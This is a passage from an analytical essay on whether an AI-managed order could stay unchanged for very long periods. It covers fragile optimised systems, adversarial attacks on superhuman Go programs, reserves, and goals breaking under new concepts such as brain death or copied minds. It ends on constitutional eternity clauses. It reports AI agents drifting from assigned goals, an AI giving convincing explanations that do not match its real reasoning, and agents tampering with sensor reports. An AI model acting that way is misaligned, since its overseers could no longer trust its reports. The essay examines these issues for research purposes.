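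In both cases OpenAI also proved a matching lower limit, and only such a proof can establish that nothing better remains to be found. Such proofs need an exact question. The result on the Fourier transform covers linear circuits, which combine numbers in one particular way, and does not rule out a faster method of another kind. Nobody knows how to state a comparable question about technology as a whole, so an order that declared itself mature would be relying on a long run of years without a major discovery. That would be very weak evidence if the order had disbanded its researchers in the meantime.

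## Why highly optimised systems break under unplanned shocks

Careful preparation for expected shocks can make unexpected ones more damaging. In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle argued that this is typical of very efficient systems, and they called the pattern highly optimised tolerance. Such systems withstand the disturbances their designers planned for but are extremely sensitive to unexpected disturbances and small design flaws.

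### Carlson and Doyle's forest

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, explain the idea with an imaginary forest on a 32 × 32 grid, where each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell. If that cell holds a tree, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. The yield is the average share of the grid that still holds trees afterwards.

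If a forester plants at random, the yield rises with the number of trees until about 59% of the cells are full. Above this critical density, a large share of the trees form one connected mass that a single spark can burn, and the yield falls towards zero.

A forester who knows where sparks usually land can get a much higher yield. Carlson and Doyle made sparks about 10^20 times as likely in one corner of the grid as in the opposite corner. A program then added trees one at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. The yield rose above 90%. The program left many firebreaks (lines of empty cells) where sparks were common and few where they were rare.

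The large patches without firebreaks are efficient only as long as sparks stay rare there. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the model exactly. In two dimensions, if *p* is the density of sparks at some place, the best size for a patch there is

*s* ∝ *p*^(−2/3).

Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the best patches are therefore 100 times larger. Suppose that sparks are 1,000 times as common in the western half of a forest as in the eastern half, and that each patch covers 0.1% of the forest in the west and 10% in the east. The average spark burns about 0.11% of the forest. If the same number of sparks then lands evenly across both halves, the average rises to about 5%, or 46 times as much. A small flaw can also increase the damage. If one tree grows in an eastern firebreak, it joins two patches, so a single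 spark can burn 20% of the forest.

Even when sparks follow the expected pattern, fire sizes in Carlson and Doyle's optimised forest have a heavy tail. An earlier explanation for heavy tails is self-organised criticality, which Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed in 1987. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) contrasts the two ideas. In the self-organised forest, trees sprout at random in empty cells, and growth and fire together keep the forest near its critical density without any design. The forest looks much the same everywhere, so the location of a spark makes no difference and one extra tree hardly matters. Its large fires result from the way it grows, whereas those in the optimised forest result from the forester's choices, so a different forester could avoid them.

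Carlson and Doyle stress that their model does not realistically represent any specific system. Newman and colleagues note that very large forest fires are much more common than the model predicts. Carlson and Doyle see the same combination of strength and fragility in power grids, computer networks and living things, but they don't measure how much of it comes from optimisation. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* applies the idea to the ageing immune system. In that model, memory cells tuned to past infections gradually replace untrained cells, so the body gets better at fighting common infections and worse at fighting rare ones, although no cell is defective. An AI-managed order that kept adjusting itself to its own history could become fragile in the same way, without any faults for error correction to repair.

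### Bode's integral

A more general claim is that designers can only trade robustness to one disturbance against robustness to another, and never create it. For one class of systems this is a theorem, named after the engineer Hendrik Bode. A feedback controller measures what a system is doing and corrects it, as a thermostat does. Let *S*(*ω*) be the size of a disturbance of frequency *ω* with the controller on, divided by its size with the controller off. If the system is stable without the controller, then

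∫₀^∞ ln |*S*(*ω*)| d*ω* = 0.

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where the controller damps disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two must balance. Suppose a controller reduces disturbances to a tenth of their size over some band of frequencies. If the amplification is spread evenly over another band of the same width, disturbances there grow tenfold, but if that band is ten times as wide, they grow by 26%. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed raises another.

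If the system is unstable without control, Bode's sensitivity integral is greater than zero, so the controller amplifies disturbances more than it damps them overall. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) uses the example of a stick balanced on end. The faster the stick would fall on its own, the larger the integral. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) relates the constraint to how much faster the system responds with the controller than without it.

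Bode's integral theorem applies only to linear systems, in which doubling the disturbance doubles the response. It also requires that the controller follow fixed rules, have an effect that fades quickly enough at high frequencies, and get no advance warning of disturbances. A society doesn't reliably meet any of these conditions. Forecasts and stored grain can reduce the harm from a drought without making floods worse. The theorem proves that some fragility is unavoidable in certain machines, but not that every gain in a society's safety causes an equal loss elsewhere.

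### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In the board game Go, players place stones and capture groups by surrounding them. The best programs learned by playing against themselves and have been far stronger than people for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained another program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. It won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo. One member of the team learned to do this without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

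The attacking program was a poor player in general. Adam Gleave, who worked on the study, told Scientific American that he and his colleagues could beat such programs fairly easily.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's existing defence, in which its developer had added ring positions to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind was too focused on local patterns. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. In the table, search measures how many possible continuations the defender examines before each move, and about 64 is enough for superhuman play.

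| Defence | New attack | Defender's search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Offers a two-stone capture | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
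| Different neural network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences gave some protection. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier attackers, and the separately trained attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack that stays the same takes little computing power. But new variants kept working, and attackers usually needed only a small fraction of the computing power used to train the defender.

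KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, that rings rarely occur when the program plays itself, so it has too few examples to learn from. Rings also have an enormous number of variants, and learning one does not teach the program the others. Training prepares the program best for the positions it meets most often, just as the forest has few firebreaks where sparks are rare. But Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no fundamental trade-off between playing well on average and playing safely, and a perfect player would do both. This fragility therefore differs from the kind that Bode's theorem describes.

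Later work has reduced the weakness without removing it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined two kinds of network and cut the estimated chance of falling for the ring attack from 70% to 24%. They tested on 24 recorded games and did not train a new attacker, the method that had broken the earlier defences. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, David Wu lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with. KataGo's project log records stronger networks in March and April 2026, newer than any version in these tests.

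The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. He had a two-stone head start, and KataGo had at most 20 seconds a move. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory, so the match adds little evidence about unfamiliar strategies.

The Go results apply only in part to an AI-managed order. Natural shocks such as volcanic eruptions are not deliberate attacks on a system's weaknesses, and the attackers in these experiments could play as many games as they needed against a copy of the Go program that never changed. An order could hide its systems and limit how often outsiders could probe them. But an insider who stole a copy could practise against it in private, and any weakness would be present in every identical copy. Attackers would also have unlimited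 time to find a weakness if the order never changed how it judged threats.

### What slack costs

A planner who expects surprises can deliberately give up some efficiency. In the divided forest, the forester could spread the same total length of firebreak evenly, so that every patch covered about 0.33% of the forest. The average spark would then burn 0.33% of the forest wherever sparks landed. With one spark a year, the forester would lose an extra 0.22% of the forest in an ordinary year but save about 4.7% of it in a year when the pattern of sparks had changed. The even layout has the higher average yield only if the pattern changes in more than about 1 year in 22, so a planner who maximised average yield would reject it as protection against a once-in-a-thousand-years shock.

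Newman and colleagues argue that average yield is the wrong target. A gambler who maximises total return eventually loses everything, but one who accepts a lower return can avoid ruin. They redesigned the forest with a penalty that grows without limit as a loss approaches the whole forest. On a 128 × 128 grid, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with a moderate penalty and to 0.888 with a stronger one, and the design eliminated losses of the whole forest. They expect that smaller patches would also limit the damage from flawed firebreaks and changed spark patterns, but they did not test this. They also warn that the average yield could fall more in other models.

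Survival matters more than the average harvest for an order that has to last. Suppose an unplanned shock stops all food production once every thousand years on average. The time needed to restore production follows an exponential distribution with an average of one year, and the order fails if its stored food runs out before then. Keeping a year's food in store takes 1% of each harvest.

| Years of food stored | Cost, as a share of each harvest | Chance of failing at each shock | Time the order has an even chance of lasting |
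|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 690 years |
| 1 | 1% | 37% | 1,900 years |
| 3 | 3% | 5% | 14,000 years |
| 5 | 5% | 0.7% | 100,000 years |
| 7.3 | 7.3% | 0.07% | 1 million years |

Storing more food is very worthwhile, since each further 1% of the harvest used for storage makes the order last about 2.7 times as long. But this result depends on long interruptions being extremely rare. If the chance that recovery takes more than *k* years were 1/*k*, the order would need more than 1,400 years of food for an even chance of lasting a million years. Storing that much would take 14 harvests a year. The order could not learn from experience which assumption was right, because it would face only one such shock in a thousand years.

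The order would also have to maintain slack that it seldom used. In this example, 90% of centuries pass without a shock, and a planner who ran down the stores in one of them would get better results than a cautious one. An order with uncontested power has no competitors pressing it to cut slack, which is an advantage over companies and most states, but it would still need to stop its own planners from cutting it.

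Variety can help where larger reserves of the same kind would not. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), programs trained against varied opponents in a fighting game were harder to exploit than programs that were not. A newly trained opponent still beat every one of them more than half the time, and people could beat them fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

A system's resilience also depends on where its spare options are. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested programs that had learned small games, mostly forms of poker, through self-play. An adversary removed some of their available moves. In the largest version of one poker game, choosing which moves to remove gave the adversary 4.8 times the advantage of removing them at random, and the programs did not recover with further training. The paper recommends preserving flexibility at the important decisions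 that a program reaches most often, rather than simply adding more possible moves.

### Whether slack removes the need to change the rules

Slack alone is enough when a shock is temporary, as the dark years after a super-eruption would be. When a shock lasts, slack only gives the order time to respond, but the existing rules will often allow a remedy. For example, if rainfall moves north permanently, the order can move its farms north.

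The premise that some shocks can be survived only by changing the rules therefore covers fewer cases than it seems to. It applies only when the shock outlasts the reserves and the order's basic rules forbid every adequate remedy. For the granary mould, a basic rule that allowed only one design of granary would forbid every adequate remedy, and seven years of stored food would merely postpone the rule change by seven years.

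The Go experiments show a similar difference between having more resources and changing the program. Extra search, which works like slack, made some attacks much less effective. One attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version of KataGo fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much, according to *Beyond the Board*. But the original ring attack could still beat an undefended KataGo that examined up to 10 million continuations per move. Retraining, which changed how the program played, reliably stopped known attacks. As one route to a robust program, Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating while an attacker is still looking for a weakness.

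A defender of the change-proof order can reply that retraining changed neither the rules of Go nor the aim of winning. Similarly, a careful founder would fix only the order's aims and a few very general rules, and leave matters such as granary design to ordinary management. This would prevent many of the cases in which a shock makes a basic rule unworkable. But the founder would still have to decide which rules were safe to fix permanently, and would be most likely to leave open those whose failure was easiest to imagine. The forester took a similar risk by leaving few firebreaks where sparks were rare.

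The founder would have to choose basic rules that work under almost every shock. If a serious shock comes once every thousand years and the order's reserves handle every shock that doesn't require changing those rules, no more than about 7 in 10,000 shocks could require a change for the order to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

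## Discoveries that undo the concepts in which goals are written

Until the mid-20th century, a person whose heart stopped lost all brain function within minutes, and a person whose brain failed soon stopped breathing. Doctors could treat the end of the heartbeat as death without deciding which organ mattered. Mechanical ventilators then began to keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance* (Halsband, 2025) describes these patients as dead by the brain standard but alive by the heart standard.

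A founder might fix only an order's aims, to avoid locking in rules that might become unworkable, but the aims can become unworkable too. They have to refer to things such as death, persons or democracy, and a discovery can separate things that one word used to cover. Stored grain and spare copies don't help with this kind of shock.

### How the law of death changed

American courts had long taken the meaning of death for granted. In 1957 a car crash killed Hugh Smith at once and left his wife Lucy in a coma. She died 17 days later without waking. A petitioner argued that the couple had died at the same moment, since neither regained consciousness after the crash. The Supreme Court of Arkansas refused to consider medical evidence for this. It relied on a law dictionary that defined death as a total stoppage of the circulation, and held that someone who is unconscious but breathing is not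 dead.

*A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), by a committee at Harvard Medical School, proposed a new criterion for death. Doctors could declare a patient dead if the patient did not react even to intense pain, made no movement for an hour, did not try to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator, and had no reflexes. They had to repeat the tests a day later and rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs as causes. The committee wanted the change because such patients were a great burden on families and hospitals, and because obsolete criteria caused disputes over organs for transplant.

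The committee thought legislatures would not need to act. Courts treated the time of death as a question of fact for doctors, so judges could accept new criteria if doctors agreed on them. It still advised doctors to declare death before switching off the ventilator, so that they would not be switching it off for someone who was legally alive. States passed statutes anyway, with different wording, and *Guidelines for the Determination of Death* (1981) describes the substantial confusion that followed. Legal and medical bodies and a presidential commission then proposed a model law. Under it, a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. Most American states adopted it, according to BioEdge (2025).

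People still disagree about whether the meaning of death changed in 1968. The committee held that doctors had found a more accurate sign of death as it was already understood. In *Changing the Conversation About Brain Death*, Truog and Miller argue that brain death fits no plausible biological definition of death. They regard it as a legal status, like "legally blind", that lets others treat a person as dead. According to BioEdge, the neurologist Alan Shewmon has found that a brain-dead patient on a ventilator can carry out virtually every function of a healthy body. If Truog and Miller are right, the legislatures changed what "death" means in law while continuing to use the same word.

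### Open texture

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most words for things in the world have what he called open texture. According to *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019), a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither past usage nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Nobody has yet needed to decide whether to call such a substance gold.

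The word "mother" was clear until one woman could supply the egg and another carry the child. This kind of gap differs from ordinary vagueness. A legislator who finds "tall" too vague can set the limit at 1.835 metres, but can't close a gap that nobody has noticed. Once a case like this arises, speakers can rule on it, let the word have several meanings, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Each repair may leave further gaps.

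The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. In his example, a rule bans vehicles from a park, and a child arrives with an electric toy car. Hart argued that legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are incomplete. They wanted a quiet park but had never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy. Better drafting would not have helped, because they had not yet formed a preference for the draft to express.

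*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The distinction matters to an AI-managed order because more research may find the boundary of "person" if a definite one already exists, but somebody has to choose the boundary if nothing has fixed it.

### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

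AI researchers call the same difficulty an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things and states that a model of the world contains. Peter de Blanc described it mathematically in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). His agent has a utility function, which scores how good each state in its model is. If the agent adopts a more accurate model, the scores still apply to the states in the old one. For example, a machine built to keep a room at a certain temperature might define temperature by the movement of atoms, then switch to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms.

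De Blanc's solution is a mapping, φ, from new states to old ones. If φ(*t*|*s*) is the probability that new state *s* corresponds to old state *t*, the new utility is

*U*₁(*s*) = Σₜ φ(*t*|*s*) *U*₀(*t*),

which is an average of the old values, weighted by how well each old state matches.

To find φ, he adds a second mapping, from old states to new ones, and looks for a pair that lets each model simulate the other. The agent translates a new state into the old model, uses that model to predict what an action would do, and translates the prediction back. The mappings are good if the result is close to what the new model predicts directly. They must also pass this test in the other direction, and the two models must predict similar observations. A program starts with random mappings and adjusts them step by step to reduce the total mismatch.

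De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The program found several solutions in ten runs, and the table gives the best. The last column shows the same mapping applied to a different goal, standing in the second of the four cells.

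| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over unchanged, but the other becomes ambiguous because the new middle cell resembles two old cells equally. The corridor is symmetrical, so its structure gives no reason to prefer either. A machine that maximises a score can work with a value of 0.5, but a guard who must keep people out of the second cell needs to know whether the middle cell counts as that cell.

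Symmetry can also produce an exact tie between mappings. Suppose the old model has two vaults that look and behave exactly alike, and the founder valued only vault A. If the new model also has two identical vaults, matching the first to A scores the same as matching the second to A. The name "A" can't break the tie, because de Blanc requires the mapping to depend only on structure. The same tie would arise if the founder cared only about an original mind and not its perfect copy.

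A missing counterpart causes a different problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent that values objects which turn out not to exist in better models, and *Ontological crisis* gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God. De Blanc's formula still returns a number in such cases because it averages the old values, but that number can never be higher than the best old value or lower than the worst. If the old model assigned 1 to "Ana is alive" and 0 to "Ana is dead", a state with two running copies of Ana gets at most 1, even if the founder, when asked, would have thought two lives better than one.

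De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. He also considered defining goals by what the agent's sensors report, so that no change of theory would disturb them. He rejected this because builders care about the world, and an agent with such a goal might tamper with its sensor reports.

### When a concept can survive a change of model

Later researchers have worked out when translation is certain to succeed. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two sets of observations but explain them with different hidden quantities. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure that anyone who knows Bob's quantity can calculate hers, whatever his is, only if hers meets two conditions. Once she knows her quantity, one set of observations must give her no further information about the other,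 and she must be able to work out the quantity from either set alone.

The second condition is needed because Bob might use the first set of observations itself as his hidden quantity. Alice's quantity must therefore be calculable from that set alone, and for the same reason from the other set alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, since it can be calculated from a sample of either of two distant parts of the container, and the two samples have nothing else in common. De Blanc's thermostat therefore has a good chance of keeping its goal. But Wentworth and Lorell note that such a quantity does not always exist.

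The condition that either observation be enough also suggests why the concept of death became unclear. For centuries, a doctor could learn nearly the same thing from heartbeat, breathing or responsiveness, so it hardly mattered which one defined death. Ventilators then made it possible for a patient to have a heartbeat but be permanently unresponsive. A person's face, memories and fingerprints have likewise all identified the same individual, and mind copying would end that. A founder can check which signs agree today, but not whether a future technology will separate them.

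*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) shows that two models can agree on how a learned concept applies to every observed case and still disagree on a new one, unless some assumption ties the new cases to the old. Two AI judges could therefore give the same verdict in every dispute for a thousand years, then disagree in the first case involving a copied mind.

Some writers conclude that values have to keep developing. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) calls continual retraining essential. In *The Specification Trap* (2025), the philosopher Austin Spizzirri argues that any fixed statement of values will fit badly in the situations that a powerful AI creates. His example is an AI trained to be transparent when that meant explaining its reasoning clearly. It later learns to give clear and convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answer. "Transparency" could now mean giving clear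 explanations or giving accurate ones, and the training examples don't settle which the trainers wanted.

His remedy is values that never stop changing, which a change-proof order has to exclude. But his example does not show that a fixed goal must fail. Most people would probably agree at once that a convincing false explanation is not transparent, because they understand why people wanted transparency. The example counts much more against written definitions and lists of examples than against a stored mind that understands the purpose.

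### Restarting the original judge

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes such a mind. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that shifting concepts are an especially difficult source of drift, and cite de Blanc. Their institution keeps one or more judges in storage, restarts them when a hard case arises, and tells them only what they need to know. Because the judges have been in storage, they have had no time to drift. After great changes, however, they may need to learn a lot, and learning it could change them.

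The authors therefore ask how anyone could distinguish drift from a sensible response to new facts. They suggest three signs of drift:

- The informed judge's wishes plainly contradict what the original clearly said.
- A less informed copy, given an accurate summary of the informed judge's reasoning, is confident that it breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken.
- The verdict depends on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the judge heard the arguments.

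To detect the last of these, the institution would restart many copies, brief each one differently, and let them compare views and comment on one another's briefings. If they still could not agree, the institution could refuse the inquiry by choosing a poor option that was certain not to be disastrous, and building simple AI systems to keep the troublesome argument away from its judges in future. An incoherent value system might then last indefinitely, because nobody would be allowed to examine it carefully enough to discover the incoherence.

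Restarting has some experimental support. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested AI agents pursuing profit in simulated stock trading. Recent models mostly kept to the goal when they started fresh, but many drifted when they had to continue from the record of an agent that had already strayed. More explicit instructions helped only some of them. These are present-day models, so the result is weak evidence about a carefully built judge, but it suggests that the record would need as much care as the judge. The hundredth restarted judge would have to learn about the first 99 rulings, since people would have arranged their lives around them.

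### An order sworn to protect persons

Suppose the founders of an order gave it the goal of protecting persons, at a time when every person had one body and one continuous set of memories. Later, engineers learn to copy minds into computers and to merge two copies into one. Someone makes a copy of herself for an afternoon's work and deletes it in the evening. The order must determine whether she has killed a person, and whether both, one or neither of two copies survive when they merge after ten years apart.

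The original judges said nothing that settles this, so no verdict contradicts them. The test with less informed copies fails in a different way. One could faithfully summarize a permissive verdict as now allowing people to delete minds that beg to go on living, and a strict verdict as requiring the order to keep a million copies of one man running forever at public expense. A judge who had never heard of copying might be confident that both verdicts break the founders' rule.

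That leaves the comparison of briefings. Suppose 90% of judges who first hear a copy compared to a newborn twin rule that it is a person, but only 30% of those who first hear it compared to a saved file agree. If half the judges hear each comparison first, 60% vote for personhood and the motion passes. If three-quarters hear the file comparison first, only 45% do, and it fails. A majority vote removes random error, but whoever chooses the mix of briefings decides the result in this case. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that the process may leave some arbitrariness, but expects it to remove a lot.

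Refusing the inquiry would work if the order banned copying before anyone had done it. Once copies exist, the order may have no option that it can be sure would avoid disaster, because whether deleting a million copies is a disaster depends on whether they are persons. Doctors in the 1960s were in the same position with patients on ventilators, because leaving the ventilator on was as much a decision as turning it off.

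The order's own maintenance makes it hard to avoid the question of whether minds in computers are persons. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that AI systems may have interests that matter morally, and that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems if done to human minds. If the judges ruled that minds in computers are persons, shutting a judge down after its verdict or resetting staff to prevent drift would arguably break the order's oath. The judges would also be ruling on their own status. The Harvard committee advised that doctors who declare a patient dead should have no part in transplanting the organs, but an order run by stored minds has no similarly disinterested judge.

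### An application of the old goal, or a new goal

One way to tell whether a ruling applies an existing goal or adds a new one is to ask whether the founders would have considered the opposite ruling a mistake. A judge who ruled that people with artificial hearts are not persons would be misapplying the oath. If the founders could have accepted either ruling on afternoon copies, a judge who chooses one is adding a new goal.

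It will often be unclear whether a discovery has changed what a word means. Before 1905, physicists took it for granted that two events either happened at the same time or did not. Einstein showed that the answer depends on the observer's motion. Shapiro and Roberts report Waismann's view that in many cases of this kind, the notion of "the same meaning" is too blurred for us to say whether a word's meaning has changed.

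A defender could avoid the question by defining the goal as whatever the stored judge decides, so that every verdict counts as applying the goal. This reply is reasonable if copies of the judge agree whatever their briefing, because the judge's character then determines the outcome and an observer who knew that character well could predict it. If the outcome depends on the briefing, the people or systems that write briefings can amend the goal, much as courts can amend a constitution by interpreting it.

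### Words that track real kinds

In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that many words have much more stable meanings than Waismann thought. On their view, people who spoke of "gold" before anyone knew about atoms were already referring to the element with atomic number 79. They could be wrong about a particular lump, and later chemists could correct them while still using the word for the same element. If a word refers to a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature whatever people believe, then new theories reveal the kind's boundary, and a goal that uses the word is still about the same thing.

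This is plausible for goals about substances and physical quantities, such as keeping plutonium away from private groups or limiting carbon dioxide in the air. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem supports it for quantities like temperature. It is less plausible for the goals founders are most likely to choose. A ban on weapons of mass destruction refers partly to known materials, but "weapon" describes a use, and inventors can find new things to use as weapons. "Democratically" depends on who gets a vote, which copying would make unclear.

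Shapiro and Roberts take no position on the theory, but point out that it is often unclear who decides whether a word is meant to name a natural kind. How people classify things also depends on their purposes. Cooks, for example, group tomatoes with lettuce, while botanists group them with oranges.

"Person" may be an intermediate case. If consciousness is a natural kind, scientists might establish that every running copy has experiences of its own. That would probably settle whether deleting a copy can harm it, but it would not settle whether merging copies counts as a death, or whether the founders meant to protect streams of experience or individual lives with a past.

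The change in the legal definition of death suggests that an order could keep the reference of its words fixed, even to real kinds, and still lose what its founders wanted from them. If death is a biological kind and Truog and Miller are right about brain death, the new statutes moved away from that kind, even if the legislators believed they were only recognising the same death in another way. The old criterion was no longer a good guide to when doctors may end treatment and take organs, and the new one restored that use. Hopster and Löhr argue that people typically rework concepts after a technological disruption mainly to preserve what the concepts were for.

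### Whether a change of rules is unavoidable

Conceptual shocks are among the best examples for the premise about changing the rules, because reserves cannot resolve them. Limiting the permanent goals to a few broad aims doesn't avoid these shocks either, since broad aims rely on words like "person" and "democratically".

But most such shocks would not endanger an order. American states used conflicting definitions of death in the 1970s, and the country's legal system survived. An order could usually make an arbitrary ruling and carry on. The premise requires cases where keeping the old rule would be ruinous. For example, a basic rule might give every person a vote in a world where a candidate can copy himself a million times before an election. If the order failed to ban copying in time, it would have to either change who may vote or hand him power. The conflict between resetting AI staff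 and protecting persons could be another such case.

The hazard rate also includes the loss of an order's goals, so a ruling can add to it without endangering anyone. Suppose a discovery forces a ruling that the founders' goal does not settle once every 10,000 years. Over a million years, there would be 100 such rulings. To have an even chance of keeping its goal through all of them, the order must have no more than about a 0.7% chance of losing it at each one. An order whose only aim was to keep plutonium out of weapons might never face such a ruling.

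## Eternity clauses and amendment procedures in constitutions

Founders of states have long tried to protect what they valued most from being undone by later governments. An eternity clause is a constitutional provision that declares another provision unamendable. It is the closest existing law comes to an order that cannot be changed.

Lawyers call a rule entrenched if it is harder to change than an ordinary law. Eternity clauses are the extreme case because they prohibit amending certain provisions at all.

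| Kind of rule | What it takes to change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | A simple majority of the legislature | Most statutes |
| Ordinary constitutional article | A larger majority, often in two chambers | Germany: two-thirds of each chamber |
| Article that needs two separate decisions | Approval now and again later, often after an election | El Salvador before 2025: half the deputies plus one, then two-thirds of the next Assembly |
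| Provision under an eternity clause | No lawful procedure exists | Germany: the principle of democracy |

By Yaniv Roznai's count in *Unconstitutional constitutional amendments* (2014), about 28% of more than 700 national constitutions have contained an unamendable provision. The share was 17% among those adopted before 1945, 27% among those adopted from then until 1988, and more than half among those adopted since. ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* lists what drafters usually protect this way, including the central pillars of the constitution, human rights, religion and the rights of minorities. It also warns that even a united parliament with strong public support may be unable to change such a provision.

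### The German clause

The best-known example is Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, the constitution West Germany adopted in 1949. It forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' basic role in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state in which all public authority comes from the people and officials must obey the law. The clause doesn't directly cover the rights in Articles 2 through 19, such as free speech and property.

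The drafters had the collapse of the Weimar Republic in mind. On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The vote was hardly free, since the police had arrested many Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the chamber. But it met the two-thirds requirement for an amendment, and this appearance of legality helped keep judges and civil servants obedient. An eternity clause can't stop a coup, but it can force whoever abolishes democracy to break the law openly, in the hope that more people will then resist.

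Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has read Article 79(3) narrowly, and in the Basic Law's first 75 years it never used the clause to strike down an amendment. In 1970 it upheld, by five votes to three, an amendment that let the intelligence services tap telephones without ever telling the person concerned, and that replaced review by a court with review by a body chosen by parliament. The dissenters argued that the clause must also guard against gradual erosion. In 2004 the court upheld an amendment that allowed the police to bug homes, but struck down much of the implementing statute because human dignity protects a core of private life. In 2009 it held that the clause also limits how much power Germany can hand to the European Union.

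Germany has remained a democracy for the 77 years it has had an eternity clause, but this is weak evidence that the clause works. By the rule of three, 77 years without a failure only put the yearly chance of failure below about 4%. No party that wanted to end democracy has come near the two-thirds majority it would need to amend the constitution, so the clause has not yet faced the kind of attack its drafters had in mind.

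### India's judge-made version

India's constitution has no eternity clause, but its Supreme Court has imposed a similar limit on amendments. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), the court ruled by seven to six that Parliament may amend any article but may not destroy the constitution's "basic structure". The majority did not agree on a list of what that structure includes, though individual judges named features such as democracy, secularism, federalism and the separation of powers.

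Parliament soon tested the doctrine. In 1975, after a lower court annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to her seat, Parliament passed an amendment with a clause barring courts from reviewing her election, and the Supreme Court struck down the clause. In 1976 Parliament declared that its power to amend the constitution had no limits, and in 1980 the court struck that down too. In 2015 the court struck down an amendment that would have given politicians a role in choosing judges.

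*Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment* (Sijoria 2018) compares the doctrine's use in India, Colombia and Benin. Critics call it undemocratic because it limits Parliament without any express limit in the text, but Sijoria thinks it has a sound constitutional basis. For an order that expects novel shocks, the Indian version has an advantage, since the founders did not have to guess which article a future government would attack. However, it lets a majority of judges decide what is permanent, and the outcome in 1973 would have been different if one judge had voted the other way.

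### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, collected data on more than 900 constitutions of independent states since 1789. Only half last more than 19 years. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, a paper from the same project, gives a mean lifespan of 17 years. About 19% are still in force after 50 years.

A half-life of 19 years corresponds to a hazard rate of about 3.6% per year, roughly 50,000 times the rate that would give an order an even chance of lasting a million years. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a state can replace its constitution and survive. If the average polity lasts about 200 years, as one study found, it would go through about ten constitutions at the modern rate. Most states that have endured did so by rewriting their rules, which somewhat supports the premise that survival can require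 such changes.

The likely causes of death include people inside the government as well as shocks from outside. In their working paper, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, treat ambitious executives as a principal threat to constitutions, and find that wars and other crises destabilise them. They also find that three features of design help a constitution to survive:

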